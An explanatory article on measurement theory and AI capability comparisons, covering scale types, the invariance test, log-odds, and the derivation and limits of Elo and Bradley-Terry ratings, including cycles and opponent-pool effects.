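# Comparing AI capability: ratings, ratios and claims that one system is "N times" stronger

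## Scales of measurement and the comparisons they allow

Measurement theory studies how numbers represent properties of things, and which conclusions from the numbers also hold for the things. It grew up in physics and psychology. It matters for artificial intelligence because people compare AI models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT) almost entirely through numbers: a rating, a percentage score on a set of test questions, a place on an index, a length of task that the model can finish. They then do arithmetic on the numbers and report the answer as a fact about the models. Six claims of this kind:

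- A model with a rating of 1500 is 25% better than one with a rating of 1200.
- A is ten times stronger than B at chess.
- A model solves 31 times as many tasks as its predecessor.
- Progress has been 90% faster since 2024.
- A model whose time horizon has doubled is twice as capable. (The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.)
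- A future AI will be 10,000 times smarter than a human.

Each of these multiplies or divides something. Whether the answer means anything depends on the kind of scale behind it.

### Types of scale

The classification of measurement scales in most textbooks grew out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide the question, and its 19 members debated for seven years without agreeing. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale was the committee's test case, thought they were really arguing about the meaning of "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events by a rule, and pointed out that different rules produce different kinds of scale.

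He classifies scales by the changes one can make to their numbers without losing anything the scale measures. Such a change, like converting inches to feet, is an admissible transformation.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | Example | What survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling that keeps different things different | numbers on football shirts | same or different |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | hardness of minerals | order |
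| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | degrees Celsius, calendar dates | differences, up to a choice of unit, and their ratios |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | length, mass, duration | ratios |

The more ways a scale's numbers can be transformed without changing what they record, the less information they carry. Suppose a model family scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years on a scale that is only ordinal, so that progress appears steady. Squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, so 100, 400 and 900 record the same facts equally well, but progress now appears to accelerate. With square roots, the scores are about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and progress appears to slow down. The data show only the order of the three models.

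Stevens's table lacks one type, the absolute scale. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter by Luce and Suppes, puts counts in this class. A count, such as the number of people in California, has a fixed unit and a fixed zero. The number of tasks a system solves is also a count, so it is on an absolute scale too.

A ratio or interval scale must be justified by some physical or experimental operation. For length, the operation is laying rods end to end. If two equal rods together reach as far as a third, the third is twice as long as either, and any sensible assignment of numbers must reflect that. Stevens denied that physical addition is always necessary, but he required some procedure for establishing that two ratios are equal. An interval scale requires only a procedure for establishing that two differences are equal. Early thermometry, for example, treated equal volumes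 of expansion as equal differences in temperature.

### The invariance test

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it. The measurement theorist Roberts gave this definition in a passage reproduced in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, and he traced it to work by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) argued that neither observation nor logic could settle statements about mass that leave out the unit. If a stone weighs four kilograms, "This stone has a mass of 4" is true in kilograms and false in pounds, while the truth of "This stone has twice the mass of that one" doesn't depend on the unit. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Meaningfulness*, Suppes's review of a book by Louis Narens, lists several other definitions,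 including one by Narens. The simple definition above is enough for claims about how much better one thing is than another.

Calling one day "twice as hot" as another fails this test because the ratio depends on the temperature scale. If yesterday's high was 10°C and today's is 20°C, today's figure is twice yesterday's. In Fahrenheit the same highs are 50 and 68, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The weather gives no reason to prefer either scale. Ratios between temperature changes do pass the test. If tomorrow's high is 40°C, the second rise is twice the first on both scales, since the rises are 10 and 20 degrees in Celsius and 18 and 36 degrees in Fahrenheit.

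The algebra is short. Replace every x with ax + b. In a ratio of differences, b cancels inside each difference and a cancels in the division:

((ax₁ + b) − (ax₂ + b)) / ((ax₃ + b) − (ax₄ + b)) = (x₁ − x₂) / (x₃ − x₄)

In a plain ratio, (ax₁ + b) / (ax₂ + b), the b does not cancel, so the result depends on the choice of b. The sample claim about ratings has this defect because Elo ratings, the points system familiar from chess, include an arbitrary constant. Adding 1000 points to every rating changes no predictions, but it turns "25% better" into "14% better".

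A statement can pass the test and still be false. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight.

On the Kelvin scale, the two days' temperatures are 283.15 and 293.15. Their ratio, about 1.04, is meaningful because zero kelvin is a physical limit rather than an arbitrary point. The energy a hot surface radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling its temperature in kelvins multiplies the radiation by sixteen, whereas the effect of doubling its Celsius temperature depends on the starting temperature.

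Stevens noted a similar pairing for time. Dates are on an interval scale, so the year 2000 was not twice as late as the year 1000, but durations are on a ratio scale because they have a true zero. Differences between points on any interval scale can likewise be compared as ratios. A claim that progress is "90% faster" compares differences per year, so it needs only an interval scale, while a claim that a system is "90% better" needs a ratio scale.

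### Logarithms: multiples become differences

If r is measured on a ratio scale and y = log r, a change of unit multiplies every r by some a and so adds log a to every y. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every y by a constant. Together, these changes give the transformations y′ = cy + d, so the logarithm of a ratio scale is an interval scale. Because log(kr) = log k + log r, a fixed multiple on the original scale is a fixed difference on the logarithmic one.

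A sound's level in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its power to a reference power. Multiplying the power by ten adds 10 decibels and doubling it adds about 3, whatever the starting level. A 60-decibel sound therefore has a thousand times the power of a 30-decibel sound, not twice the power. Stevens held that only ratio scales properly allow logarithmic transformations like this one.

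Converting an interval scale to a ratio scale is riskier than the reverse. Raising 2 to the power of an interval-scale number gives something that looks like a ratio scale, but its ratios depend on the unit. A gap of 10 Celsius degrees becomes a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The same gap is 18 Fahrenheit degrees, which becomes a factor of 2¹⁸, or 262,144. A difference on an interval scale therefore gives a definite multiple only if something outside the scale fixes how many units make a doubling. The definition of the decibel does this for sound power, and the odds of winning can do it for the claim that A is ten times stronger than B at chess.

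### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p / (1 − p). An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds and run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with zero at an even chance.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds, base 10 | Log-odds, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 0.1 | −1 | −2.30 |
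| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 66.7% | 2 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 90.9% | 10 | 1 | 2.30 |
| 99.0% | 100 | 2 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 | 6.91 |

Starting from an even chance of success, three successive tenfold increases in the odds add equal amounts to the log-odds, but they raise the probability by about 41, then 8, then less than 1 percentage point. A tenfold increase cuts the failure rate to roughly a tenth when success is already very likely, and multiplies the success rate by roughly ten when success is very unlikely. For example, it raises a 0.1% chance (odds of 1 to 999) to 0.99%.

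A phrase like "N times better" can mean several things. If one system succeeds 90% of the time and another succeeds 99% of the time, the second has 1.1 times the successes, a tenth of the failures and 11 times the odds of success. All three comparisons are correct, so an advertiser can choose the most flattering one.

The logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, converts log-odds back into a probability: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the natural log-odds. An x of −1 gives 27%, 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

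Many statistical models of games and tests feed a gap into this curve, either one player's strength minus the opponent's or a test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Statisticians call the assumed curve the link function. Because only the gap enters the curve, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predictions, so the zero of such a scale is a convention, like the zero of Celsius.

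### Two conditions on a claim

Besides supporting the arithmetic, a scale has to measure what the claim is about. This second condition is easier to forget because the algebra doesn't reveal when it fails. A novel of 200,000 words is twice as long as one of 100,000, but its length doesn't show that it is twice as good.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts some common AI measurements by Stevens's types. A position on a leaderboard is ordinal. A capability score from item response theory (a family of models that estimate abilities and task difficulties together from who solved what) would be on an interval scale. Training time, energy use and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are on ratio scales. These ratio scales measure what goes into a model, but the claims are usually about what the model can do. Calling a model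 "ten times as capable" because it has ten times as many parameters would therefore need a further argument.

Several of the sample claims give ratios that may be valid for what was measured but not for capability in general. Tasks can be counted, so "31 times as many" may be exactly right for a given list of tasks, but it is little evidence of general ability. Working hours have a true zero, so a time horizon can double, but that doesn't establish that capability has doubled too. The claim "10,000 times smarter than a human" has a more basic problem, because the speaker has not named a scale.

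Even saying that one system is "better" than another can be unjustified. Perrier points out that if one system beats another on some tasks and loses on others, there may be no single ranking to assign numbers to. Luce and Suppes leave ability testing out of their chapter because, they say, no axioms underlie its scores, and some critics doubt that abilities are quantities at all.

### Does the type of scale dictate the statistics?

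Stevens also concluded from his classification that each type of scale permits only those statistics that its admissible transformations leave unchanged. Under this rule, medians suit ordinal data, but means and standard deviations need at least an interval scale. Statisticians have argued over the rule ever since.

The reason is that rescaling ordinal grades can change which average is higher, even when the grades stay in the same order. Suppose model A gets grades of 1 and 9 on two tests and model B gets 4 and 5. A has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. Taking square roots keeps every grade in order, but the means become 2 for A and about 2.1 for B, so B now comes out ahead on the same evidence. Stevens was not very strict about avoiding such averages, though. He admitted that most scales in psychology are ordinal and that psychologists average them anyway, often with fruitful results.

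The most famous attack on the rule is a parable by Lord (1953), a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, a Professor X sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen buy 1,600 of them and complain that their numbers are too low. A statistician finds that the machine's entire stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's numbers have a mean of 50.3. He divides the difference of 4 by 16, multiplies by the square root of 1,600 and gets 10, a value that random sampling produces less than once in a hundred times whatever the shape of the distribution. The professor protests that nobody can add football numbers, because they are only labels. "The numbers don't know that," the statistician replies. The professor then draws over a billion samples of his own, and only two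 have means as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's. The statistician has used a calculation that the rule forbids to detect that somebody tampered with the machine.

The first replies mostly missed the interesting question of why the calculation caught the tampering. Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, joked that if Bob Smyth wears number 2 and Joe Faguda wears number 6, then by the statistician's methods three Bob Smyths make one Joe Faguda. The joke is correct about the players, but it doesn't answer that question.

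Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord’s statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain this by arguing that the statistician's conclusion concerns the machine, specifically how strongly it favours low numbers. The mean measures that bias on an interval scale. To show this, they imagine drawing alternately from two machines. The bias of the mixture is the average of the two biases, much as mixing equal volumes of water averages their temperatures. On this reading, Lord's statistician obeyed Stevens's rule without noticing. Lord conceded a good deal in a follow-up note a year later, where he recommended methods that rely on order alone for conclusions about an ordinal property that hold whatever scale is used. Zand Scholten and Borsboom found only three citations of that note.

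Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, make the more serious case. At a reception, guests received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest checked whether her number matched, which treats 126 as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, with ticket 56, worked out that he had come too early, which uses only the order. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that the scale type depends on the question and on background knowledge, and that an analyst who fixes it in advance will miss things. Zand Scholten and Borsboom accept that the same numbers can represent several properties, but deny that this undermines a modern version of Stevens's theory, in which numbers have a scale type only in relation to a particular property.

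The two camps are closer than their language suggests. *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics* (Adams, Fagot and Robinson, 1965) had already proposed judging a statistic relative to the statements people make with it. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves recommend that analysts, after reaching a conclusion, check whether the data can plausibly support the kind of scale it requires. This check is the important part when comparing AI models. Anyone may divide a rating of 1500 by one of 1200, but it is a mistake to read the result as "25% better".

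The objection holds only as a point about approximation, which Velleman and Wilkinson take from the statistician John Tukey. Real instruments have calibration errors, so their units are never perfectly equal, and treating every slightly uneven scale as ordinal would waste information. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, likewise argues that the division between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse to capture what researchers believe about their measures. Suppose the claim that progress has been 90% faster since 2024 rests on an index with unequal units, and all the recent progress took place at the upper end. If a unit there represents 10% less real improvement than a unit lower down, progress has been about 71% faster. If it represents half as much, progress has slowed slightly.

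## What an Elo rating difference means

Elo ratings come from chess, where they predict how two players will score against each other even if they have never met. Arpad Elo developed the system in the 1950s. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, and FIDE, the world federation, followed in 1970 (Levanzov 2026, *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating*). Public rankings of language models now use the same scale. In its modern form, a rating is based on the logarithm of a number called the player's Bradley-Terry strength, so "ten times stronger" can be true of players' strengths but is meaningless when applied to their ratings.

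### From strength to rating

The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a positive number, the player's strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, for example, A wins three games in four. Each game is like a raffle in which A holds three tickets and B holds one.

The Elo formula follows in a few steps. B's chance of winning is b / (a + b). Dividing A's chance by B's cancels the a + b and leaves the odds:

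odds of A beating B = a / b

Logarithms turn this ratio into a difference:

log₁₀(odds) = log₁₀ a − log₁₀ b

An Elo rating multiplies the logarithm of strength by 400 and adds a constant c, which is the same for every player:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + c

Let D be A's rating minus B's. The constant cancels in the subtraction, so

D = 400 × log₁₀(a / b), and therefore a / b = 10^(D/400)

Dividing the top and bottom of a / (a + b) by a gives 1 / (1 + b/a). Putting in the value of b/a gives the Elo formula:

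P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Many chess games end in draws, so chess players read a rating difference as an expected score, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. The odds are then the ratio of the two players' points over many games.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds, or ratio of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 50 | 57% | 1.33 to 1 |
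| 100 | 64% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 120 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |

The number 400 is partly a historical accident. According to the University at Buffalo's *Chess Ratings* (2024), a set of course notes, the US federation already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, using a rougher system that Kenneth Harkness had devised in 1950. Elo probably wanted a gap of one class to mean a 75% score, or odds of 3 to 1. Log₁₀ 3 is about 0.477, and rounding that up to one half makes 200 points worth half a unit of the logarithm and 400 points a whole unit. Because of the rounding, a one-class gap gives a score of 76%, while a 75% score needs a gap of only 191 points.

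Draws also affect what "ten times stronger" means in chess. A rating gap determines only how two players split the points, so the stronger player scores ten times the opponent's points but doesn't necessarily win ten times as many games. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, fitted a formula for the chance of a draw to about 2.1 million games between players rated 2000 or higher. It implies that a 2600 player with the white pieces draws about 32% of games against a 2400 player. The expected score is 76%, so the stronger player should win about 60% and lose about 8% (ignoring the small advantage of moving first). The points split roughly 3 to 1, but wins outnumber losses by about 7.5 to 1. Between a 2200 and a 2000 player, who draw less often, the same 200-point gap gives fewer than 6 wins per loss.

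### Where the model comes from

The model is older than Elo's system. Ernst Zermelo, a German logician better known for set theory, published it in 1929 as a way to rank chess players. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses, including wine tasting, journal citations, animal behaviour and the development of language models.

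Elo originally assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around a true strength, following a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the better performance on the day wins. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a model of this kind in 1927 for people's judgements between two stimuli. Levanzov reports that long-term observation of results later favoured the logistic curve in the Elo formula above.

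Elo's assumption that a player's performance varies from game to game can still produce the logistic curve. Berg shows that it does if the bell curve is replaced with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side, and every player has the same spread. A player rated 2500 would then perform between 2229 and 3049 in about 95% of games.

According to Hamilton and colleagues, the normal and logistic versions usually give very similar results in practice. The choice matters more when the gap is large and somebody wants to express it as a multiple. If each player's performances have a standard deviation of 200 points, as Elo chose, both curves give an expected score of about 76% for a 200-point gap. For an 800-point gap, the normal curve gives 99.8%, or odds of about 430 to 1, while the logistic curve gives 99.0%, or 100 to 1. The same ratings could therefore produce a fourfold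 difference in how many times stronger one player is said to be, depending on the curve.

With the logistic curve, unlike the normal curve, odds multiply along a chain of players. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A is a 6-to-1 favourite over C. In symbols, (a/b) × (b/c) = a/c, where c is now C's strength. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that if odds multiply in this way and a single number sums up each player, the model must be Bradley-Terry.

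Hamilton and colleagues also describe an argument by Thomas Jech that makes the rule look natural. Suppose A and C never meet, but both play B. Jech counts it as a win for A over C if A beats B and B beats C, and as a win for C over A if C beats B and B beats A. He ignores the other combinations. With the odds above, the probability of a win for A is 2/3 × 3/4, or 6/12, and the probability of a win for C is 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, a ratio of 6 to 1. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues call "a little bold".

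### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula from a theory of how people choose. His choice axiom, published in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), relates choices from a short menu to choices from a longer one. If S is a part of the full menu T, and item i is in S, then

P(choose i from S) = P(choose i from T) / (sum of P(choose k from T) over every item k in S)

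Under the axiom, removing an option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two of the others. Suppose someone picks tea 50% of the time, coffee 30% and cocoa 20%. If the café runs out of cocoa, tea and coffee keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so the person picks tea 62.5% of the time and coffee 37.5%.

Luce's choice axiom implies that each item has a positive strength, and that the chance of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of the available items. An obituary of Luce in Decision Science News calls this the ratio rule. If two items have strengths a and b, the chance of choosing the first is a / (a + b). The rule can also describe a game if we treat the result as a choice of which of the two players wins.

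In Luce's version, strength is on a ratio scale, like the physical quantities that Narens and Luce (1986) discuss. The strengths in the café could be 50, 30 and 20, or 5, 3 and 2, since multiplying all of them by the same number changes no probability. No other change preserves all the probabilities. If two sets of strengths give the same odds for every pair, then a/b = a′/b′, which rearranges to a′/a = b′/b, so the new strengths must all be the same multiple of the old ones. Ratings are logarithms of strengths, so they are on an interval scale.

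### Why 2800 is not twice 1400

A grandmaster rated 2800 is among the best chess players in the world, while someone rated 1400 is an ordinary club player. The two-to-one ratio of their ratings doesn't measure how much stronger the grandmaster is.

As with the earlier example of 1500 and 1200, adding the same constant k to everybody's rating changes no predictions, because the Elo formula uses only differences. The rule for updating ratings isn't affected either. After a game, a player's new rating is

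new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

where K controls how fast ratings move. (FIDE uses 40 for new players and 10 for established players above 2400.) The expected score hasn't changed, so the player gains or loses the same number of points as before, and the shift of k lasts forever. No result of any game could show which of the two scales is the right one.

Adding a constant k to both ratings changes their ratio to (2800 + k) / (1400 + k). For example, subtracting 1244 from both gives 1556 and 156, which would make the grandmaster about ten times as good. Other choices of k can produce any factor above 1. The statement that the grandmaster is twice as good therefore fails the invariance test, because its truth depends on k, which has nothing to do with chess.

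Levanzov notes that the US chess federation set the average registered club player's rating at 1500 and could have picked any other number. Language-model ratings follow the same convention. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) computes them as 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ, where θ is the natural logarithm of a model's strength, and describes the result as a scale "on which only differences are meaningful".

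The statistician Nate Silver also used 1500 as the starting point when he rated American football teams. Another set of course notes, the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), gives the Buffalo Bills a rating of 1704. The notes' author has a chess rating of 2372, and he points out that the higher number doesn't mean he ranks above the Bills.

Other changes to the scale do affect the predicted scores, even if they keep all the players in the same order. In March 2024 FIDE compressed the ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000, because predictions based on the ratings had become unreliable, mainly in that part of the scale. A player rated 1000 moved to 1400, and one rated 1500 moved to 1700. The gap between them fell from 500 points to 300, which lowered the stronger player's expected score from 95% to 85%.

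The difference between two Elo ratings can be converted into a definite ratio of strength. A grandmaster rated 2800 and a club player rated 1400 are 1400 points apart, and 10^(1400/400) is about 3,200, so within the model the grandmaster is about 3,200 times as strong. This ratio stays the same if the federation adds a constant to every rating.

### What it means to double a player's strength

Suppose a player's strength rises from s to 2s. The rating rises by

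400 × log₁₀(2s) − 400 × log₁₀ s = 400 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 120 points

Doubling a player's strength adds about 120 points to their rating, wherever they start on the scale. A novice who goes from 800 to 920 and a grandmaster who goes from 2600 to 2720 have both doubled in strength.

The doubling has the same effect on the odds against every opponent. Against an opponent of strength t, the odds go from s/t to 2s/t, whatever t is. For a player whose strength rises from 1 to 2:

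| Opponent's strength | Odds before | Odds after | Expected score before | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9% | 17% |

Within the model, "A is twice as strong as B" means that A's odds of beating any third player are twice B's. This holds whatever unit strength is measured in, because changing the unit multiplies all three players' strengths by the same number, which cancels in the odds.

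The statement doesn't mean that A scores twice as many points as B against other opponents. A scores nearly twice as many against a much stronger opponent (17% to B's 9% in the table), but can't score twice as many against an opponent B already beats more than half the time. A player's overall winning percentage isn't a measure of strength, because it also depends on who the opponents are. *Multi-Opponent James Functions* (2015) contrasts a family of formulas that take a competitor's winning percentage as its worth with Luce's theory, in which worth has to be inferred from the results of particular contests.

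Two players' winning percentages can be used to compare their strength if both are measured against the same opponent. Suppose one player beats an average opponent 80% of the time and another beats that opponent 60% of the time. Their odds of winning are 4 and 1.5, so the first player is 4/1.5, or about 2.7, times as strong as the second and should win about 73% of their games against each other. This assumes that A's odds against C equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. Real results follow this rule only approximately, both in chess and in ratings based on human votes.

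### In what sense Elo is nonlinear

People often say that the Elo scale is "exponential" or "nonlinear". Whether that is right depends on what they are comparing it with:

- Against log-odds it is a straight line, since the log-odds of beating a given opponent rise by the same amount with every extra point.
- Against strength it is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies strength by ten, so strength grows exponentially as the rating rises steadily.
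- Against expected score it is an S-shaped curve. As a player climbs from 1600 to 2400 in steps of 200 points, the expected score against a 2000 player goes 9%, 24%, 50%, 76%, 91%. The gains are about 15, 26, 26 and 15 percentage points. The next 200 points add only 6.

Gaining 200 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by 3.16, whether the player starts in the middle of the table or at the top. The bend in the S-shaped curve therefore doesn't show that improvement gets easier and then harder.

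### Which measure gives the size of a gap?

An online argument about the range of human ability shows how much this can affect a conclusion. The participants wanted to know how far Magnus Carlsen, who holds the record for the highest FIDE rating, is above an ordinary player. They agreed on the Elo formula and on rough ratings of 0 for someone who makes random moves, 1000 for the median player and 2850 for Carlsen. Yet one side concluded that the gap from the median player to Carlsen is less than twice the gap from the random mover to the median player, while the other concluded that it is more than a hundred times as large.

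| Measure of the gap | Random mover to median player | Median player to Carlsen | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating difference | 1,000 | 1,850 | 1.85 |
| Odds | 316 to 1 | 42,000 to 1 | 133 |
| Expected score | 99.7% | 99.998% | 1.003 |

(The odds here are extrapolations. Upsets become so rare above 400 points that games hardly test the formula, and Levanzov notes that FIDE treats larger gaps as if they were 400.)

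The participant who favoured odds argued that ratings are logarithms, so equal steps in rating represent exponentially growing differences in chess ability. On this view, a fair comparison of two gaps has to undo the logarithm first. The argument has some merit, because a small difference in rating can represent a large factor, as it can on the decibel scale.

The main reply was that gaps should add up. A player as far above the median player as the median player is above the random mover would be rated 2000. A player the same distance above that one would be rated 3000, which is higher than Carlsen. So the gap between Carlsen and the median player, supposedly 133 times as large as the gap between the median player and the random mover, is less than twice as large.

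The same participant gave an example from training. A player gains 50 points by doing puzzles every day, then another 50 by studying openings. Each gain multiplies the player's odds by 1.33, and together they multiply them by 1.78. Measured by rating, the two gains are twice the improvement of one. The ratio of the odds multipliers, 1.78 / 1.33, makes them only about 1.33 times the improvement of one. If each gain had been 200 points, that ratio would be 3.16. It seems odd that the value of two equal improvements, relative to one, should depend on their size.

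The expected score depends only on the rating difference, so a 200-point gap, or "class unit", gives the same expected score at every level of play. In the University at Buffalo's notes on cognitive tendencies, 11 such units separate an adult beginner, rated about 600, from the world champion.

If strength is the true linear measure of ability, then gaps in ability are differences in strength, and the second gain was larger than the first. Starting from a strength of 100, the puzzles add 33 and the openings add 44, much as a savings account earns more interest in its second year. This view is consistent, but it doesn't support the figure of 133, which comes from dividing one ratio by another. If the random mover has a strength of 1, the median player has 316 and Carlsen has about 13.3 million, so the gap from the median player to Carlsen is about 42,000 times the gap from the random mover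 to the median player.

Expected score has a different appeal, since points decide tournaments. For a club choosing someone to play a single game against a median player, Carlsen and a 2000-rated player are practically interchangeable. But expected score can't exceed 100%, so it barely separates players who are both much stronger than their opponent. It also doesn't add up across rating gaps. A 100-point advantage gives an expected score of 64%, and a 200-point advantage gives 76%.

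Suppose the gap between two players depends only on the odds between them, grows as those odds grow, and adds up along a chain, so that the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The odds multiply along the chain, so the measure has to turn multiplication into addition. Logarithms are the only increasing functions that do this, and changing the base only changes the unit. A chart that shows players as points on a line, for readers to compare the distances by eye, therefore needs the rating scale. On that scale, Carlsen's gap is 1.85 times the other one.

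"Ability" could refer to either strength or its logarithm, because the two make identical predictions about every game. The choice of strength as the quantity to take ratios of is also a convention. If we define a player's "power" as the square of strength, a player with power p beats one with power q with probability √p / (√p + √q), and no prediction changes. But a 400-point lead then means a hundred times the power, although it is still only ten times the strength. The usual definition is preferable because its ratios equal the odds, which people can estimate by counting the points scored in games. Anyone who uses "ten times stronger" to mean odds of 10 to 1 should state that meaning.

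An engineer can measure the power of a sound in watts, without using decibels, and so check how much power a given number of decibels represents. Chess results provide no similar independent measure of ability. One participant in the argument suggested instead measuring the hours a player needs to find a new opening move as good as the established ones, and guessed that Carlsen would be at least 100 times better than the median player by that standard. Hours have a true zero, so that ratio would be meaningful, but it would describe only the invention of openings and needn't match any of the figures in the table.

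## How ratings depend on opponents, judges and the form of the contest

A gap between two Elo ratings converts into a single ratio of strengths only if one number per player accounts for the results. Otherwise, the ratio changes with the choice of opponents, the length of the match or the people who vote. All three can affect rankings of language models.

### The product rule

A single strength number for each player can give the odds for every pairing only if, for any players A, B and C, A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C. The odds multiply this way in the Bradley-Terry model.

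Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that some set of Elo ratings reproduces every winning probability if and only if this condition holds. In their logarithmic form, the condition is that for any three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero.

The rule is enough because we can choose any player R as a reference and define every other player's strength as their odds of beating R. By the rule, A's odds of beating B are A's odds of beating R multiplied by R's odds of beating B, which equals A's strength divided by B's.

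Without the rule, the ratio of A's strength to B's can depend on which third player they both face. Suppose A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, and C is a 2-to-1 favourite over A. Head to head, A looks twice as strong as B. But against C, A's odds are 1 to 2 and B's are 2 to 1, so A looks a quarter as strong as B.

### Cycles and lopsided results

Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case of a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, which predicts an even chance in every pairing, although paper beats rock every time.

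Real programs can form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind fitted Elo ratings to the results of seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle, including an AlphaGo variant built on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another built on a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Pairing | Actual score of the first program | Score predicted from Elo ratings |
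|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo against policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% |

The ratings pick the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues picked the right favourite in all three, with predictions of 72%, 98% and 55%, by giving each program two extra numbers besides its rating. These numbers add a term to the log-odds that depends on the pair. The added term improves the predictions, but it also means that the ratio of two programs' strengths no longer determines their results against each other.

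A game can also break the product rule without any cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of games among three players in which A usually beats both B and C, and B usually beats C. The order is clear, but Elo ratings can still rank B above A. Suppose A wins 55% of games against each of the others, while B wins 95% against C. If each pair plays 100 games, A scores 110 points, B scores 140 and C scores 50.

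Balduzzi and colleagues show that fitted ratings make each player's predicted total score equal their actual total. B has the highest total here, so the fitted ratings put B about 77 points above A and predict that B will win 61% of their games, although A wins 55% of them. Without C, the same games between A and B would put A 35 points ahead.

Bertrand and colleagues replace the single rating with two numbers per player, u and v, and set the log-odds of player 1 over player 2 to

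u₁v₂ − v₁u₂

If every v is 1, this expression is the ordinary difference between two ratings. If the game has no cycles, the numbers can be chosen so that every v is positive, and the expression can then be rewritten as v₁v₂ × (u₁/v₁ − u₂/v₂). The order of the players depends only on u/v, while the v's determine how strongly a given lead in u/v affects the results. This method puts the three players above in the right order, and Bertrand and colleagues report that it also predicts results in real games better than Elo does. It can show that one player is stronger than another, but not that one is N times stronger.

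Chess also has some of this structure. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) sorted bands of players into clusters. A large cluster means that its members have no clear order among themselves. A plot of cluster size against strength had the shape of a spinning top, widest in the middle. The plot had this shape whether strength was measured by average rating or by win rate.

### Who else is in the pool

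The choice of opponents affects only the precision of the ratings when the product rule holds, but it can change the ratings themselves when the rule fails. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of an opponent that a player beats can inflate the player's rating. For example, if rock-paper-scissors has two scissors players and everyone plays everyone else once, rock scores 2 points out of 3, each scissors player 1.5 and paper 1. Rock has the highest rating and paper the lowest, even though paper always beats rock.

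To fix this, they weight the opponents using a second game, in which two people each choose a player from the pool and the chosen players compete. In the equilibrium of that game, the two pairs of scissors share the weight that a single pair would have had, so adding copies does not change the ratings.

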